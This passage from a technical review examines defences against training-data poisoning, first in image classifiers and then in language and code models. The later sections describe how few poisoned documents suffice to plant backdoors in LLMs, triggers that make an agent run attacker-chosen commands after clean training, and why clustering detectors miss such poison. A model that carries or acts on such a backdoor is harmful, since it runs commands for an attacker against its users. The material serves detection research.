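| Telltale | 1.24% | 620 |
| CT | 6.59% | 3,295 |
| *ASSET* | 37.02% | 18,510 |
| Telltale with k-means and two clusters | 50.97% | 25,485 |

The last row shows why Telltale uses DBSCAN, which can return a single cluster. Telltale's false positive rate of 1.24% is still about twice the maximum of 0.61% that the abstract gives for all the evaluations. Telltale also caught 94.65% of the poison in a set of spoken digits, which is below the abstract's minimum detection rate of 95.52%.

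Unlike AGPD, Telltale needs no verified clean samples, but the defender must control a full training run and continue it well past the point where the loss levels off. The method also assumes that clean samples behave similarly enough to form one dense cluster at the chosen radius. It was not tested at a poisoning rate of 10%, at which half of the target class in CIFAR-10 is poisoned. This omission may matter less than it would for a method that clusters within each class, because Telltale examines the dataset as a whole. On Tiny ImageNet at a 1% rate, where poison makes up two thirds of the target class, it caught at least 98.4% of the poison.

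### Predictions with part of the network switched off

Another signal is how stable the network's prediction is under dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's activations. Dropout is normally used during training to prevent the network from relying too heavily on any one activation. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) instead trains the network without dropout and turns it on afterwards. At the right dropout rate, the predicted class changes for about 80% of clean images but almost never for poisoned ones.

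Let $c$ be the class the network predicts for $x$ without dropout, $P_c(x)$ its confidence in that class, and $P_c^{(i)}(x)$ its confidence in the same class on the $i$th of $k$ runs with dropout. The score is the average loss of confidence:

$$\text{PSU}(x)=P_c(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c^{(i)}(x).$$

A low score is suspicious. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the clean images that changed class under dropout moved to the target class. Li and colleagues suggest that training biases the network towards certain classes, and that this bias determines the prediction when dropout removes the details of an image. The trigger is a strong enough clue to survive dropout. But a bias towards one class isn't proof of an attack, because in a network trained on clean data, about 60% of the training images that changed class also moved to a single class.

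PSBD was tested at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, and at 1% or 2% for Adaptive-Blend, one of the attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to suppress the separation. Averaged over the 10% tests and the Adaptive-Blend tests, it caught 99.4% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, 95.5% on traffic signs and 92.9% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates of 13.6%, 19.2% and 12.1% respectively.

PSBD produces these false alarms because it flags every training sample that scores below the 25th percentile of a clean validation set, so it will flag many clean samples even when there is no poison. The validation images need no labels, but the tests used a set 5% the size of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. PSBD also chooses the dropout rate by finding the largest gap between the training set and the validation set. At a poisoning rate of 1%, poison can contribute at most one percentage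 point to that gap, so ordinary differences between images the model has trained on and images it hasn't could determine which dropout rate PSBD picks.

The comparison with older methods needs some correction. On Tiny ImageNet, SPECTRE is listed as catching 52.2% of the poison in six attacks. With 10,000 poisoned images drawn evenly from all classes, the target class would hold about 10,450 images, and a filter that discards half of every class could remove at most 5,225 of them, or 52.2% of the poison. SPECTRE's ranking must therefore have been close to perfect, and its score was low because of the limit on removals. One of the six attacks is nominally clean-label, but the target class originally held only 0.5% of the data, too little to supply poison at a rate of 10%. PSBD's result for that attack is therefore weak evidence about correctly labelled poison.

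### How much clean data the new methods discard

Applying the formula for false alarms shows how differently these detectors behave in practice. The table converts some published CIFAR-10 rates into numbers of images.

| Method and attack | Poisoning rate | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGPD, CTRL | 5% | 2,494 of 2,500 | 5 | 99.8% |
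| Telltale, BadNets | 1% | about 500 of 500 | 84 | 86% |
| Telltale, Narcissus | 0.05% | 24 of 25 | 305 | 7% |
| PSBD, BadNets | 10% | 5,000 of 5,000 | 4,680 | 52% |
| PSBD, Adaptive-Blend | 1% | 491 of 500 | 9,108 | 5% |

Although the two lowest shares are similar, acting on the flags would lose far more clean data in one test than in the other. Discarding everything Telltale flagged in the Narcissus test removes nearly all the poison and only 0.6% of the clean data. Doing the same with PSBD in the Adaptive-Blend test removes 18% of the clean data. Inspecting 9,599 flagged images by hand would be slow, and it might not help with clean-label poison such as Narcissus, because a person would see a correct label on every image.

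## Backdoors in language and code models

The detectors described so far mostly look for poison inside a class. A large language model generates text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its training data have no classes to search. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can poison the data for either stage. In pretraining, the share of poisoned data needed to plant a backdoor can be so small that there are almost no poisoned samples to cluster. In fine-tuning, poisoned examples can still form a group, but the defender has to find it without class labels.

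### About 250 documents, whatever the size of the corpus

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each corpus also contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

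With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it didn't. The effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, when they had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

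A second backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The researchers suspect that the number of separate updates on poisoned data matters.

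The same pattern held for fine-tuning. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed attack success on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that a small, roughly constant number of poisoned examples is also enough to backdoor a safety classifier, sometimes with little loss of robustness.

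### What a vanishing share does to separability

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Without class labels, the whole corpus acts as a single class, so the within-class share ε equals the poisoning rate $p$. For such shares, the table gives the distance between the poisoned and clean means that each separability formula derived earlier requires. Distances are in standard deviations of the clean data, which are assumed to vary equally in all directions.

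| Poison | Share (ε) | Distance for the corrected spectral lemma | Distance for k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 images in a CIFAR-10 class | 4.8% | 12σ | 3.7σ |
| 0.1% of a text corpus | 0.1% | 78σ | 25σ |
| 250 documents, 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 410σ | 135σ |
| 250 documents, 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 1,900σ | 630σ |

In the two CIFAR-10 experiments examined earlier, the measured distances were about 4σ and 5.6σ. There is no evidence that poisoned documents lie hundreds of standard deviations from clean ones.

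The lemma is stricter than necessary, but the less demanding conditions don't rescue the method either. Suppose that the corpus has $n$ documents, of which $m$ are poisoned, and that each representation has $d$ numbers. For the poison's direction to stand out from chance variation at all, the earlier threshold becomes approximately

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma} > \frac{(dn)^{1/4}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

If clean documents are as long as poisoned ones, the largest corpus holds about 155 million documents. With $d$ = 4,096 and $m$ = 250, the distance must exceed 56σ for this corpus and 26σ for the smallest model's corpus. A constant number of poisoned documents therefore becomes harder to find as the corpus grows, although this requirement rises much more slowly than the other two. The theorem for robustly rescaled data requires a still smaller distance, but even with 64 dimensions it would require on the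 order of $10^{21}$ documents.

Clustering could work if the defender first narrowed the search. At a distance of 4σ, k-means works only if poisoned documents make up at least 4.2% of the group being clustered, so the 250 poisoned documents would have to lie in a group of no more than about 6,000. Sorting the corpus by topic would produce such a group only if the poisoned documents shared a narrow topic.

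False alarms do less harm in a large text corpus than in a small image collection. Discarding 0.1% of the largest corpus would remove about 155,000 documents, with little effect on the model. It is difficult, however, to find a score that places nearly all the poisoned documents in that 0.1%. Computing a score based on representations also requires a model that has already learned the backdoor, so a developer following the usual procedure would have to pretrain the model twice.

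### A backdoor that survives later training

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the 72 models went through no realistic later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more serious case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

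The experiments tested two kinds of trigger: a rare string that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input, and ordinary text that could occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows attack success after all training was complete, for the more effective of two kinds of poison.

| Parameters | Ordinary text as the trigger | Rare string as the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
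| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are not comparable with the attack success rates in earlier sections. Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each prompt and counted a success if at least one run produced the command. They argue that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If every prompt had the same chance $s$ of success in a single run, the reported rate would be

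$$1-(1-s)^{32}.$$

An $s$ of only about 8% is then enough to produce a rate of 92.7%. If some prompts are more vulnerable than others, the average chance per run is higher, but it can't exceed 92.7%. By the same calculation, a rate of 10.5% corresponds to an average chance of between 0.35% and 10.5% per run.

All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned and clean text, so the differences come from model size. Larger models learned or retained more from the same documents, which is worrying because the most capable models are far larger than these.

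A poisoning rate of 0.1% still amounted to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues lowered the rate for the largest model with the rare string, attack success fell from 20.0% at 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. They attribute the slight rise to noise, as each rate had only one run. The 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiments, but had far less effect. The comparison is loose, because the behaviour was harder to learn and the model went through more clean training afterwards, but it does show that 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

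Tests on ordinary inputs did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. They never produced the attacker's command in response to ordinary command-line requests.

### Clustering fine-tuning examples

A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand examples, so a few hundred poisoned ones can make up several per cent of it. Clustering is therefore more promising for fine-tuning data, even if the defender has to treat the whole set as one class.

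CUBE, a method from 2022, fine-tunes the model on the untrusted data and clusters the examples by their last hidden representation with a density-based algorithm. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested CUBE on Llama-2-7B in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024), using three attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with a poisoning rate of 10%.

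CUBE found every poisoned example in all 12 tests but also discarded many clean ones. Its F1 scores ranged from 25% to 70%, and the lowest score implies that it discarded about 69% of the training set to remove the 10% that was poisoned. Clean examples had formed several clusters of their own, like the natural subclasses that cause errors in activation clustering. On one dataset, the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 47% to 38%.

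Their own method, GraCeFul, groups examples by what each would teach the model instead of by how the model represents them:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each example with respect to the weights of the output layer, before any fine-tuning.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the gradient as a sum of slow and fast waves, and keep the slowest 1/64.
3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers with PCA.
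4. Split the examples into two groups by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups.
5. Discard the smaller group.

GraCeFul found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples on three datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA. Its recall and F1 scores on WebQA imply that it flagged almost no clean examples there. Attack success fell to zero in all 12 tests, so the missed examples were too few or too weak to install a backdoor. On one dataset, filtering took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for the fine-tuning.

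The formula for the gradient suggests why poisoned examples group together without a shared label. Let $h_t$ be the representation just before the $t$th token of the answer, $q_t$ the model's predicted probabilities for that token, and $u_t$ a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the gradient is

$$(q_1-u_1)\,h_1^\top + (q_2-u_2)\,h_2^\top + \dots + (q_T-u_T)\,h_T^\top.$$

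In these attacks, every poisoned answer ended with the same misleading sentence. That sentence adds similar terms to each poisoned example's gradient, so it probably has the same role as the target label in a classifier. GraCeFul might do worse against a backdoor whose answers varied more.

### Scoring each example separately

GraCeFul still relies on poisoned samples being the minority. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with CUBE at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Both methods' average F1 scores fell to 50% or less when the rate was above 50%, and both also did poorly when poison was very rare. These failures match the upper and lower limits found for images. But here the data has no classes to divide it, so the upper limit applies to the whole fine-tuning set, and an attacker can't reach it with a small overall poisoning rate, as was possible with a hundred image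 classes.

GradSentry avoids clustering. It takes part of the same output-layer gradient and computes its 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in different directions. With $p_j = \sigma_j/\sum_l \sigma_l$, the score is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j.$$

A score near 0 means that one direction dominates, and a score of 1 means that all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to score higher. The method sets its cut-off in the gap between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

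In 16 tests at a poisoning rate of 10%, GradSentry detected every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero. It also detected every poisoned example at all rates from 1% to 90%. Its weakness was false alarms on WebQA, where F1 scores of 70% to 73% imply that over 40% of the flagged examples were clean.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high scores to the need for a poisoned example to teach both the normal answer and the response to the trigger. Answer length could be a simpler explanation. Each token adds one term to the gradient, so an answer of $T$ tokens can have at most $T$ non-zero singular values, and its score can't exceed $\log T/\log 16$. If the loss covers only the answer, a clean answer of six tokens scores at most 0.65, below the default cut-off. The attacks added a whole sentence to answers that are typically short in such datasets. GradSentry may therefore be partly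 detecting longer answers, and tests with long clean answers would help to settle this.

### Searching for repeated elements

A trigger has to recur in the training data for the model to learn it. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this repetition to find triggers. The method first counts how many training examples contain each word, phrase, sentence structure and writing style, and treats any that occurs in more than 0.5% of the examples as a candidate trigger.

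The defender selects frequent words as candidate triggers, which reduced 15,104 words to 368 candidates on a set of film reviews. Most candidates are harmless, since common words such as "the" are also frequent. To test them, the defender trains a model on the untrusted data and adds each candidate to examples that lack it. A candidate counts as a trigger if adding it makes the model assign at least 85% of these examples to one label. The defender then removes every example that contains a trigger and trains the model again.

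The method was tested on text classifiers, with four attacks on each of three datasets. Average attack success fell from 93.4% to 11.2%, while accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Most of that 11.2% was probably ordinary error, because models trained on perfectly cleaned data averaged 10.0%. CUBE averaged 20.8%, but much of the difference comes from one test in which it failed completely.

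The two methods differed more clearly on clean-label poison. On film reviews, attack success was 95.5% after CUBE and 10.8% after the search for repeated elements. The search doesn't depend on a mismatch between label and content, because a repeated trigger is just as frequent when the labels are correct.

The search also worked at every poisoning rate tested, from 0.85% to 20%, leaving attack success between 10% and 12%. CUBE left it between 12% and 26%, with its two worst results at the two lowest rates. These tests don't show what happens when most of a class is poisoned. Half the poisoned reviews already had the target label, so with two balanced classes, only a third of the target class is poisoned even at the 20% rate.

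On a hate-speech dataset, the method also flagged three offensive words that the attacker had not planted but that do predict the "offensive" label. A bias in clean data can make a word behave like a trigger, and the test can't distinguish such a word from a planted trigger.

The frequency limit is the main obstacle to using this search on larger datasets. The film-review set had 6,920 training examples, so a poisoning rate of 0.85% meant about 59 poisoned examples, enough for an attack success rate of 89.5%. If 59 were also enough in a set of 100,000, the trigger would occur in 0.06% of the examples, well below the limit. In the largest pretraining corpus, 250 documents would be about 3,000 times too few to reach the limit. A lower limit would catch rarer triggers, but the defender would have many more candidates to test.

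Wang and colleagues also tried the method on Alpaca 7B, a text-generating model. At a 1% poisoning rate, it reduced the attack's success rate from 44.5% to zero and barely changed the quality of the answers. They tested only one attack, during fine-tuning, so the result provides little evidence about pretraining.

### Spectral signatures for code

Code models give the clearest evidence against a simple trade-off between attack strength and detection. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tests the spectral filter on models that describe what Python code does. This task has no class labels, so ε equals the poisoning rate. The tests covered 252 combinations of attack, poisoning rate and filter settings. Without a defence, every attack had a 100% success rate, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

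In its usual setting for code, the filter scores each example along the ten directions of greatest variation and removes 1.5 times as many examples as the attacker poisoned. The table compares attack success after filtering with this setting to the best result from any setting tried.

| Trigger | 1% poison: usual | 5% poison: usual | 5% poison: best | 10% poison: usual | 10% poison: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
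| Identical each time | 0% | 98% | 28% | 100% | 42% |
| Varied at random | 0% | 100% | 4% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to the surrounding code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 14% |

The filter worked best when there was the least poison, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Poison made up at most 10% of the data, so the reversal of outlier scores at poisoning rates near one half can't explain the failures. The number of poisoned examples left behind is a more likely cause. The published figures imply that at a 5% poisoning rate, one filter caught about 97% of the poison with the identical trigger, but the attack still succeeded 28% of the time. Across all tests, the share of the remaining data that was clean predicted the defence's success much better than the share of poison caught, with rank correlations of 0.76 and 0.31.

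The choice of settings mattered most at 1% poison, where attack success averaged 11% after filtering with ten or more directions and 98% with three or fewer. This fits the earlier finding that a small amount of poison often doesn't create the widest direction. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error. Results for the best settings are optimistic because the researchers identified those settings by measuring attack success, which requires knowing the trigger.

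A small test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, was less encouraging. At a 1% poisoning rate, increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 halved the attack success rate for two triggers, to 12.5% and 50%, but left it at 100% for the identical trigger. All the reported rates are multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have used very few examples.

### Which parts of the argument carry over

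Here too, neither the poisoned agents nor the poisoned code models did noticeably worse on ordinary inputs, so a developer who relies on standard benchmarks would miss the backdoor. More poisoned data still strengthens an attack that is too weak, as the increase from 100 to 250 documents shows.

Poisoned examples also form a group in fine-tuning, at least when they share an output as well as a trigger. The evidence doesn't show whether poisoned documents form one in pretraining. Even if they do, the attacker doesn't have to add more of them as the corpus grows, so an effective attack doesn't have to leave a visible group. The clustering results at poisoning rates of 1% and above are therefore little evidence that clustering would detect an attack on a web-scale corpus.

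Hu and colleagues recommend looking more closely at where pretraining text comes from, but they expect filters to miss some poison. They consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by confining the agent to a restricted environment or asking a person to approve risky commands. Such checks don't depend on how much poison the training data contained, but they protect only against harmful actions they can detect.
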